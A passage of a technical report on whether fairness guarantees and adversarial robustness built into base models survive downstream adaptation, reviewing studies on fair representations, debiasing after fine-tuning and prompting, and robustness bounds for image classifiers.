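This can happen with eight customers per group. Six of the older customers and two of the younger ones would repay a loan, and in each group half of the repayers and half of the defaulters would buy insurance. The insurance classifier then meets equalized odds on loans. But the perfect loan classifier fails equalized odds when somebody uses it to sell insurance, because it accepts three of the four older buyers and only one of the four younger ones.

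In both examples, somebody uses a classifier for the wrong task. A hostile lender might do this, but a lender that cares only about accuracy would use the perfect classifier for repayment, which satisfies equalized odds automatically. The theorem therefore shows that a representation can't force hostile parties to be fair, but not that ordinary parties will be unfair. It also doesn't apply directly to the representations developers have, which allow good but imperfect accuracy.

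When parties seek only accuracy, a developer can't judge a representation's fairness one feature at a time. Lechner and colleagues construct a population of twelve people and a feature unrelated to both group and outcome. Adding this feature to one set of features raises the unfairness of the most accurate classifier from 0 to 1/3, while adding it to another set lowers the unfairness from 1/6 to 0.

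### Guarantees for tasks the representation predicts well

Shen and colleagues reply with a narrower guarantee, which covers only the tasks for which the representation is informative. They describe it as showing what is possible when the population doesn't shift.

Two numbers describe a representation. The first, α, is the total variation distance between the groups, so a small α means that the representation hides the group well. The second, β, is 1 minus the same distance between people with positive and negative outcomes, so a small β means that the representation predicts the outcome well. Seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps behind demographic parity and equalized odds, provably have limits that grow linearly with α and β.

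The extreme case shows why predicting the outcome helps. If α is zero, the representation has the same distribution in both groups. If β is also zero, the representation determines the outcome. Among people with the same outcome, it must therefore have the same distribution in both groups, so every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds. The single bit that satisfied parity but violated equalized odds doesn't contradict this, because nobody could use that bit to predict repayment without knowing the group.

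This also doesn't contradict the theorem of Lechner and colleagues. If the representation determines a task's outcome and has the same distribution in both groups, the groups must have equal success rates on that task. The theorem doesn't apply to pairs of tasks where the groups have equal success rates on both.

When success rates differ, α and β can't both be zero. Let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates in the two groups. Its acceptance rate in a group can differ from the true success rate by at most the error rate there, so

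|p₀ − p₁| ≤ α + e₀ + e₁

The earlier example of a lender with perfect foresight is the best case for α = 0. The lender approved 65 of every 100 applicants in each group, though 80 would repay in one group and 50 in the other. Its error rate was 15% in each group, and the two rates add up to exactly the 30-point difference in repayment rates.

The restriction therefore gives up the most on tasks where the groups' outcomes differ, which is where fairness is most in dispute. The developer also can't compute β for a task it has never seen, so it can't tell a lender whether the guarantee is useful. In experiments on tables, images and faces, Shen and colleagues trained representations without the labels of the later tasks. Predictions on those tasks became fairer, and all the limits they computed held.

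### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A developer estimates the distance between groups from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, let the user choose both a maximum parity gap and the probability with which the limit must hold. Their method works as follows:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
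2. It uses one part to train an encoder that is likely to pass a fairness test.
3. It uses the other part to compute an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier, with the chosen confidence.
4. If the limit is low enough, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

If an encoder fails, the procedure doesn't test another on the same data, because with repeated tests one would eventually pass by luck. The upper limit comes from the mutual information between the representation and the group, which measures how much each reveals about the other, so it doesn't rely on an adversary.

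The method assumes that all later tasks share one joint distribution of inputs and groups and differ only in what they predict. The guarantee therefore does not cover the branch where z = 1 for 80% of applicants in one group and 30% in the other. It also covers only demographic parity, the easier definition of fairness to satisfy when the task is unknown.

The limit based on mutual information was also too loose to be practical. A successor paper, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that such limits typically can't support a guarantee while keeping the representation useful. Its test instead uses an adversary trained separately after the encoder is finished.

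Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that the gap is at most 10 points. The adversary's guesses have a gap of 6 points on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people whose data was not used in training. If its rates are near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the upper limit is 10.4 and the encoder fails. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to 3.1 points, and the encoder would pass with the same gap of 6.

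The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but the real one is a trained approximation. The stated confidence therefore accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for the chance that somebody builds a better adversary. In experiments on three datasets, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their method kept unfairness within the chosen limit with the desired probability. Six competing methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. These results are good evidence about the classifiers they tried, but a hostile party may use others.

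### Erasure for a known task

A developer that knows the task can hide group membership separately among people with each outcome, as equalized odds requires. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trains a representation with a known task's labels and derives limits on the unfairness of heads that later replace the original one. Their strength depends on how training weights the outcomes. For example, weighting each outcome by its frequency gives a weak limit for rare outcomes.

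He and colleagues prove that this aim conflicts with hiding the group in the whole population. Suppose a loan score averages 1 among repayers and 0 among defaulters, in both groups. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, the groups' overall averages are 0.8 and 0.5. To make these averages equal, the score must either stop separating repayers from defaulters on average or differ between the groups among people with the same outcome. Whenever group and outcome are associated, a representation with a useful linear signal for the task can't have equal group means both overall and within each outcome.

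In a test on 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others. Erasing the tube information across all patients together reduced a linear head's score on the task from 0.907 to 0.731, where 0.5 is chance. Erasing it separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung left the score at 0.865.

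The separate version didn't leak noticeably more. Attackers who knew the diagnosis detected the tube with a score of 0.767, compared with 0.771 after ordinary erasure. Both are far above chance, mainly because neural networks could still find the tube. The advantage also depends on a strong link between group and outcome. On the face photographs, where most links were weak, the improvement across all pairs of attributes failed the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

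The separate erasure needs examples labelled with both the attribute and the diagnosis, so a developer that doesn't know the task can't use it. Where nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either a nonlinear erasure method, which they don't provide, or controls outside the representation, such as access restrictions and data use agreements.

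## What remains of a developer's fairness measures after adaptation

Guarantees for frozen representations no longer hold once a lender fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning can change the representation. A developer can debias a model by training or editing it to treat groups more equally, but experiments only partly support the hope that it will stay fairer than an ordinary model after fine-tuning. If the lender only prompts the model, the weights and any bias in them stay as the developer left them.

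### Three early studies of fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the hope directly on RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the model on one task while reducing its bias.
2. They discarded the head.
3. They fine-tuned the rest of the model, with a new head, on another task and did nothing about bias.

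One of the tasks was detecting hate speech, where classifiers often flag harmless sentences like "I am a Muslim" because they mention a group. In the first step, the researchers therefore penalized the model for relying on the names of groups. Afterwards they took 77,000 template sentences, compared the false positive rate for each group's name with the overall rate, and added up the gaps. The table shows the totals for posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, with lower totals being fairer.

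| Final task | No earlier task | Earlier task, not debiased | Earlier task, debiased | Debiased during the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab (after Stormfront) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront (after Gab) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Debiasing on the earlier task helped, but much less than debiasing on the final one. At least 70% of the improvement over having no earlier task came from the extra training on hate speech, which lowered the total even without debiasing. Debiasing the earlier training had a larger effect when both rounds of training used posts from the same collection, with a total of 10.0 compared with 17.7 after ordinary earlier training.

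The benefit disappeared when the tasks were less alike. Jin and colleagues debiased a model that predicts occupations from biographies, then fine-tuned it for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in accuracy between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 after ordinary training on biographies. A model that was never trained on the biographies had a smaller gap than both, at 8.0 points.

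Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They also used RoBERTa, but changed it before fine-tuning. In some versions they removed gender-related directions from the word vectors, in others they added random noise, and in others they skipped pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version to predict occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed.

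The changes made little difference. No matter how strongly the researchers debiased the model, it recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often from biographies that had originally used "he" as from those that had used "she". Even the model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, so the fine-tuning data alone were evidently enough to produce it.

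A regression gave a similar result. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A reduction in the base model's bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. In a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, the base model's bias mattered more than it had for the biographies, but still less than the data.

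Pretraining can still affect a model's fairness after adaptation. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men's and women's biographies, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity group made the toxicity classifier fairer only if it had not been pretrained. One pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and the researchers suspect it learned this from how people use the word online. A lender therefore can't rely on adjusting a few counts in its loan files to remove a pretrained model's bias.

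*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether bias measured inside a model predicts bias in its applications. The researchers studied word embeddings, an older kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector. A common test of these, WEAT, compares how close male and female words lie to words about topics such as careers and family. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, froze them, and trained hundreds of models on them to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech in English or Spanish. WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with the bias of the finished models across tasks and languages. The clearest relationship appeared in pronoun resolution, where the application test and WEAT both used words for careers.

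### Why their conclusions differ

The three studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they changed and measured different things. Jin and colleagues taught the model to classify text without relying on group names, a skill that a later hate-speech classifier can reuse. Steed and colleagues altered word vectors without teaching the model any task, so the model could still learn the biased associations from the new data during fine-tuning. They say their results tend to support those of Jin and colleagues, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

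The WEAT finding concerns measurement, so a developer could still reduce bias in later applications without having an internal score that shows it. Such scores depend heavily on the choice of words and test data. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the application tests and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but little or none for hate speech. Even where WEAT showed no bias, an accuracy gap of about 10 points remained in coreference. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a previously reported correlation disappeared when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset from the one used for the application. The internal score then explained only 2.5% of the variation.

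Freezing the model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When Jin and colleagues froze the debiased model and trained only a new head, bias fell in one of three transfers and rose in the other two, and the classifiers became less accurate. They suggest that a head on a frozen model is more limited and so relies on crude cues. Freezing the model preserved no fairness guarantee because their debiasing method had not provided one for the representation.

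### Fine-tuning newer language models

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and most lenders would now fine-tune a model that already follows instructions. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (*Efficiency vs. Alignment*, 2025) fine-tuned four such models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on ordinary conversations. They tested the 235 resulting versions on questions that reveal stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as nationality and sexual orientation. Fairness often changed even though the training data were harmless. The changes also depended on the base model, since Llama was fairly stable and Mistral varied the most.

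Soft prompts disturbed fairness more than LoRA and a similar method did, even though soft prompts leave the model's weights unchanged. A lender that trains a soft prompt therefore can't assume that the developer's fairness measures are intact just because the weights haven't changed.

A model's average accuracy can rise while its fairness on some characteristics gets worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three models to be fairer about gender, then tested them on questions that lacked the information for a definite answer. Average accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points in each model, but fairness on some other characteristics declined. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decline on sexual orientation was highly significant. If a developer has debiased a model for race and a lender then fine-tunes it to treat men and women alike, the lender should test for racial bias again.

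Careful selection of training data doesn't prevent such changes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned only on answers appropriate in their original setting, but carried the behaviour over to settings where it was inappropriate. Checking each training example wouldn't have revealed the problem. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The evaluation targeted settings where such carry-over was likely, so a lender shouldn't expect increases that large.

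*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) computed a set of weight changes that debias a base model, and found that the same changes also debiased instruction-trained versions of it. The paper infers that any model fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased. But the experiment applied the changes after instruction training, so it doesn't show that debiasing would survive a customer's later training. It does suggest that a developer could publish a debiasing patch for customers to apply after their own training.

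### A constraint that the lender can undo but not ignore

Debiasing a model can affect a lender that adapts it, even when the debiasing doesn't last. Hopkins and colleagues studied a developer that trains a model to satisfy a fairness constraint and a downstream party that adapts it to satisfy a different one. They call the adaptation fine-tuning, but in their theorem and their experiment the downstream party trains only a linear head.

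Suppose the developer has made its model's output nearly independent of age. The lender wants to use age, because it helps predict repayment, but must treat men and women alike. Let g record how much each feature in the representation changes, on average, per decade of age. If r is the lender's head, its score changes per decade by

r · g = ‖r‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between r and g. The developer's own head, w, obeys the same formula, so the developer can keep the output steady in two ways.

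If a developer constrains only a model's output, the model can still carry age in its features, with a head that cancels it. Suppose the two features change by g = (0.5, −0.49) per decade of age and the developer's head has weights w = (1, 1). The output then changes by only 0.01 per decade. A lender that uses a head with weights r = (1, 0) instead gets a change of 0.5 per decade, which undoes the constraint with no effort.

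The developer can instead make the features themselves nearly insensitive to age, say with g = (0.01, 0). The lender then needs a weight of 50 on the first feature to get a change of 0.5. This weight restores the age signal, but it also magnifies everything else in the feature. If that feature differs by 0.02 between men and women, the lender's scores for them differ by 50 × 0.02 = 1, which makes the lender's own fairness problem worse.

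This is the idea behind the theorem, which bounds the size of r from below by how far the lender loosens the developer's constraint, and from above by how strictly the lender enforces its own. Both bounds are weaker than they look because they depend on the direction of r, which the lender chooses. The proof shows this dependence for both bounds, but the theorem's statement mentions it for only one. In the example, suppose a second feature also differs by 0.02 between men and women but carries no information about age. A weight of −50 on it cancels the difference and keeps the age signal. This hurts the lender only if the second feature also contains something that makes the score less accurate. The theorem therefore explains how a discarded constraint can still hinder the lender, but it doesn't prove that it must.

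The evidence for this comes from an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The task is to identify the kind of bird, and the background serves as the sensitive group. Hopkins and colleagues trained ResNet18, a small image network, with fairness penalties of various strengths. They then repeatedly retrained its final layer with penalties of their own choosing, until they had over 10,000 models. For each base model, they plotted accuracy against unfairness. The upper edge of the plot, called the frontier, shows the best accuracy available at each level of unfairness.

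Whatever fairness penalty the developer applied, some retrained models were about as unfair as those built on an unconstrained base, so the penalty didn't limit how unfair a retrained model could be. But the stronger the penalty on the base model, the more accuracy a downstream party had to give up for the same fairness. The developer's choice of fairness measure affected this trade-off more than the downstream party's choice did, and matching the two gave no consistent advantage.

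Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy more than enforcing equal false positive rates, as one would expect from the data. Water birds made up two thirds of the images with water backgrounds and half of those with land backgrounds, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 17 points but no false positives in either group.

The base model and the retrained ones had the same task and the same kind of images, which makes the comparison clean but omits the cases that most worry a developer. A lender's loan-screening task would be new to the base model, and full fine-tuning could change features that stay fixed when only the final layer is retrained. The penalty on the frontier might then be smaller, and the lender might also inherit less fairness.

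### Prompting a biased model

Researchers found a much stronger link between a model's bias before and after adaptation when the model was adapted by prompting. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reported a high correlation for gender bias in coreference. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues extended the work to more characteristics and to attempts to reduce the bias.

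One study gave four models sentences like "The mechanic called the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. It first used the model's raw next-word probabilities, then a multiple-choice prompt with or without three worked examples. The biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For other characteristics, tested with questions, the lowest correlation for each characteristic ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

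Using the same measure before and after adaptation avoids the mismatch in the earlier studies. But a high correlation shows only that the pattern of biases persists, not that the biases stay the same size. If a model's biases for three occupations are 60, 20 and −40 points, and a prompt halves all of them, the correlation between the original and new biases is exactly 1.

Prompting often reduced the bias. In Llama 3 8B, a plain multiple-choice prompt lowered the average bias from 36.9 to 27.8 points. All of that improvement came from sentences where grammar allows only one answer, where the bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points. For ambiguous sentences, it rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. The larger Llama 3 70B improved on both kinds of sentence. If loan decisions work similarly, a smaller model would be most biased about applicants whose files don't settle the question.

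Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama 3 8B by prompting. An instruction to avoid bias lowered the average by only 2 points, and asking the model to reconsider its answers made the bias slightly worse. Replacing gendered words with neutral placeholders before asking the real question lowered the average much further, to 5.7. But in the other three models, the pattern of bias remained strongly correlated with the original. Stating the reverse of the stereotypes in the prompt also reduced the bias in Llama 3 8B, but it reversed the pattern, which a lender would not want.

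These models are now old. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested more capable ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on hiring decisions. In earlier studies, simple anti-bias prompts could remove the bias in stripped-down tests. Those prompts stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Neutralizing the directions for race and gender in the models' activations brought the differences below 2.5% in every case. A lender can make this change itself if the model's weights are open, but must rely on the host if the model is hosted.

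More detail in a prompt doesn't always increase bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models set mortgage rates for simulated applicants who differed in race. The racial gaps were larger and more frequent when the prompt gave only a credit score than when it also listed income and loan amount. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. For a lender, the safest conclusion is that testing one prompt for fairness gives little information about another.

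### What the developer can tell each lender

The developer can tell a lender that fine-tunes the model what it did to reduce bias, how strongly it applied each constraint, and what it measured afterwards. It can also say that debiasing on a similar task has made some later models fairer. It shouldn't say that the lender's loan screener will be fair, or present a score measured inside the base model as a forecast of the screener's fairness. The lender's own data may well matter more than anything the developer did, so the lender has to compare error rates across groups after its final round of training. The developer should also warn that a strong constraint may reduce the screener's accuracy even if the lender discards the constraint. Offering a version without the constraint would let the lender measure that loss.

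A lender that only prompts the model can rely more on the developer's measurements, because it uses the same weights the developer tested. If the developer found that the model favours one group, the lender should assume its screener does too until a test shows otherwise. The developer can suggest prompts that have reduced the bias, but shouldn't present the instruction "do not discriminate" as a safeguard.

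The test should use the lender's complete prompt. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a design that would suit a lender. Its 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications match in income, credit score and other details relevant to risk but carry names associated with different races, so any consistent difference in decisions within the pairs is due to the name. Such a test can't reveal unequal error rates among real applicants, because measuring those requires records of who repaid. But the lender can easily repeat it whenever it rewrites its prompt or the host updates the model.

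## When robustness to manipulated inputs carries over to new tasks

A lender may disagree with the developer about fairness, but almost every user wants a model that a few altered pixels can't fool. The attacker is usually an outsider, such as a patient who submits a doctored scan to be treated sooner. The developer and the hospital both want to stop such attacks, and the developer needs to know whether the robustness it trains into a base model will remain after the hospital adapts the model.

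### Training against the worst alteration

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct output, L for the loss, and δ for an alteration within the permitted limit. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the alteration that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep the resulting loss low on average.

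If an attacker can shift each value in a weighted sum by up to ε, the most the score can fall is exactly ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. For the hospital's scan tool in the earlier example, that was 0.6, enough to reverse the verdict. A tool that used only 20 of the 100 values, with weights of the same size, could lose at most 0.12. If it scored the same scan at 0.3, the attack could not change the patient's "urgent" verdict. But it ignores 80 values that may carry some information, so it may do worse on unaltered scans.

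Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst alteration by projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the scan.
2. Compute how the loss would change if each brightness value rose slightly.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the limit back to it.
5. Repeat several times, then update the model's weights on the altered scan.

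This search isn't guaranteed to find the worst alteration. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all similar, which suggests that attacks of this kind rarely do much better. Under attack, their best models correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

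Searching for attacks makes training expensive. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that takes one hour to train normally on one graphics processor and 20 hours adversarially. If a hundred hospitals each trained that network, adversarial training would take 1,900 extra hours in total. It would be cheaper for the developer to do it once, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), which studies transfer through prompts, suggests that the developer could recover the cost by licensing the model. The cost may still deter developers. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4.6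 million for training GPT-3 normally, which would become $92 million with the same twentyfold increase.

Xing and colleagues also offer a theory of why the hospital might inherit the benefit. They study networks with one hidden layer, whose units pass on a signal only if it exceeds a threshold. In their data, each input contains only a few of many possible features. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a scan shows a shadow with strength 1 and no fracture, and the attacker can add 0.1 to the fracture signal. A unit that responds to both features receives 1.1, so the false signal gets through. If each feature has its own unit, the fracture unit receives 0.1 and passes on nothing. The attacker can then tamper only with features that are present, such as the shadow.

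One proof shows that networks whose units respond to a mix of features can reach nearly the lowest possible ordinary loss, while the lowest loss under attack requires nearly every unit to respond to a single feature. If pretraining has separated the features completely, ordinary training on the new task is enough to give a robust model. Real base models have far more layers than the networks in the proof, and their features are unlikely to separate so cleanly.

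### How much an attack can raise the loss

Two theorems in Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, require no such assumptions about the network. They apply to any frozen representation g with a linear head W on top, however the developer trained g. Both depend on how far an attacker can move the representation. The average of that distance over n inputs is the sensitivity score:

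S = (1/n) Σ max over δ of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖

The first theorem limits the damage to the average loss on those inputs:

loss under attack − ordinary loss ≤ C · ‖W‖ · S

C is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the head's outputs change, which is 2 for the usual classification loss. With that loss, ‖W‖ is the length of the longest weight vector in the head, which has one vector per class. The proof takes three steps:

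1. The loss on an input rises by at most C times the largest change in any of the head's outputs.
2. Each output is a weighted sum of the representation's entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it changes by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance the representation moved.
3. The alteration that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the representation furthest, but it can't move it any further than that one does. Averaging over the inputs gives the bound.

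Nern and colleagues extend the bound from a sample to the whole population by adding a margin for sampling error. This requires a capped loss and a sample of inputs that the hospital didn't use to train the head. With 10,000 inputs, a cap of 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14.

The bound is loose. For one head that Nern and colleagues trained, ‖W‖ was 4.4 and S was 0.98, so the loss could rise by up to 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6, but their attack raised it by only 0.74. When they penalised large weights in training, ‖W‖ fell to 2.1 and the attack raised the loss by 0.46. However, a smaller rise in loss doesn't always mean that the attacker fools the model less often, because halving every weight in a head halves the bound without changing any predictions.

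### A safe margin for each input

The second theorem deals with predictions directly. Suppose the head gives class y the highest score on input x. No permitted alteration changes that prediction if every one of them moves the representation by less than

min over other classes j of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

where f_y is the score of class y and W_y is its weight vector. This is the normalised margin. Doubling all the weights doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the hospital can't enlarge the margin by rescaling the head.

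Suppose the hospital's tool now has three verdicts and represents a scan as (2, 1). The weight vectors are (3, 4) for "urgent", (3, 1) for "soon" and (0, 0) for "can wait", so the scores are 10, 7 and 0.

- Against "can wait", the gap in scores is 10 and the weight vectors differ by (3, 4), which has length 5. The margin is 10/5 = 2.
- Against "soon", the gap is 3 and the weight vectors differ by (0, 3), which has length 3. The margin is 3/3 = 1.

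The smaller figure is the limit, so the verdict is safe if every attack moves the representation by less than 1. In this example the limit is exact, because moving the representation to (2, 0) gives "urgent" and "soon" 6 points each.

When the representation moves by a vector m, the gap between y and j changes by (W_y − W_j) · m. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this change is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ ‖m‖, so a move shorter than the margin can't close the gap.

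The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An attacker may be able to move the representation a long way, but not in the harmful direction. On one task, the model still gave the right answer under attack for 42.2% of images, while only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it kept its prediction. Meeting the condition as measured doesn't quite guarantee robustness, though, because Nern and colleagues estimated the movement with a search like Mądry and colleagues', not an exact calculation. A better search might find a larger movement, just as a better adversary might find traces of group membership in a representation that seemed clean.

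### Linear heads and fine-tuning compared

Nern and colleagues took two image models that other researchers had adversarially trained, one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They adapted each model to three new tasks without further adversarial training: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (natural and city scenes). The table shows accuracy on unaltered images followed by robust accuracy. The sensitivity scores were measured before adaptation.

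| Pretraining data | New task | Sensitivity | Linear head | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
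| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

The two halves of the table aren't comparable, because the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range for the CIFAR-100 model but only 1/255 for the ImageNet model. On the CIFAR-100 model, a linear head always had the highest robust accuracy. Fine-tuning that model on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy but lost nearly all of the robust accuracy. On the ImageNet model, a head for Fashion-MNIST had no robust accuracy, and fine-tuning raised it to 63.5%.

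The sensitivity score explains most of this. The CIFAR-100 model scored 1.0 on its own pretraining images and 0.98 on CIFAR-10, so its representation was about as steady on the new task as on the old one. Fine-tuning on unaltered images did not preserve that steadiness and raised the score to 8.93. The ImageNet model scored 1.27 on its own images but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, so its representation gave the head no robustness on the new task. Fine-tuning adapted the representation to pictures of clothes and lowered the score to 9.0.

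The score doesn't reliably indicate how robust a fine-tuned model is, though. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 model scored 6.68 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.86 on Intel Image, but its robust accuracy was 40.0% on the first and 7.5% on the second. Nern and colleagues also could not predict robust accuracy after fine-tuning from the score before it. Training the head first, the remedy for feature distortion, helped in some cases and hurt in others.

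Part of the ImageNet model's collapse also comes from how the images were prepared. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels a side turns each pixel into a block of 64, which is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the images only to 128 pixels, the head's robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. The sensitivity score was still 12.7, so the images themselves also differ from ImageNet's in ways that affect robustness. A cleaner test used the same CIFAR-100 photographs with increasing amounts of blur. From no blur to the heaviest blur, the sensitivity score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, though ordinary accuracy fell by less than four points. A model used at a hospital with an older, blurrier scanner could therefore lose much of its robustness without the hospital's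 usual tests revealing it.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split for transformers adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. Without adversarial training on the downstream task, a linear head had robust accuracy at least 20 points higher than any other method on Caltech256, an image dataset of everyday objects. It had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10.

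### Checking a new task without its labels

The sensitivity score needs no labels, whereas the fairness measures require applicants' groups and, for equalized odds, their outcomes. The hospital can therefore compute the score from a few hundred scans that no doctor has read, before deciding what to predict from them.

The developer can't do this for the hospital because it doesn't have the scans. The score on the developer's own data is a poor substitute. The ImageNet model, for example, scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on pictures of clothes. Demographic parity is similar, since it can also hold for every task on one population and fail when the population changes.

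The developer can promise that, for any head whose weight vectors have length 1 or less, an attack will raise the average loss on a given set of inputs by no more than twice the sensitivity score on those inputs. This covers every task, including ones nobody has thought of, so it is a binding in the sense defined earlier, apart from the uncertainty in measuring the score. The promise is weak, though, because with a score of 0.98 the loss may rise by 1.96, enough to reduce the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 13%. It also holds only for attacks up to the size the developer tested. The head on the CIFAR-100 model had 42.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attacker allowed to alter the images twice as much reduced this to 18.4%.

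### Starting from an ordinary base model

Most downstream parties don't have a robust base model to start from. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues observe in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) that nearly all widely used models in public repositories are non-robust.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer normally, using seven methods to produce 231 models. They attacked the models repeatedly during training with alterations of up to 1/255. Robust accuracy first rose with ordinary accuracy, then peaked and fell. On Caltech256, it typically reached about 25% after 400 steps and ended near 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues think the model first uses its pretrained features and later learns details of the new data that predict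 the answer but are easy to tamper with. A hospital that saves several copies during training and attacks each one could choose a copy with a better balance of ordinary and robust accuracy than the final one.

The best method depended on the task. Training only the bias terms gave the best trade-off on the two CIFAR datasets, while small inserted modules did best on three harder tasks, such as telling 200 species of bird apart. Linear heads and full fine-tuning were both below average on CIFAR-100 and on the birds. This is consistent with the good results for heads on the CIFAR-100 model above, since a head can only preserve robustness that the base model has.

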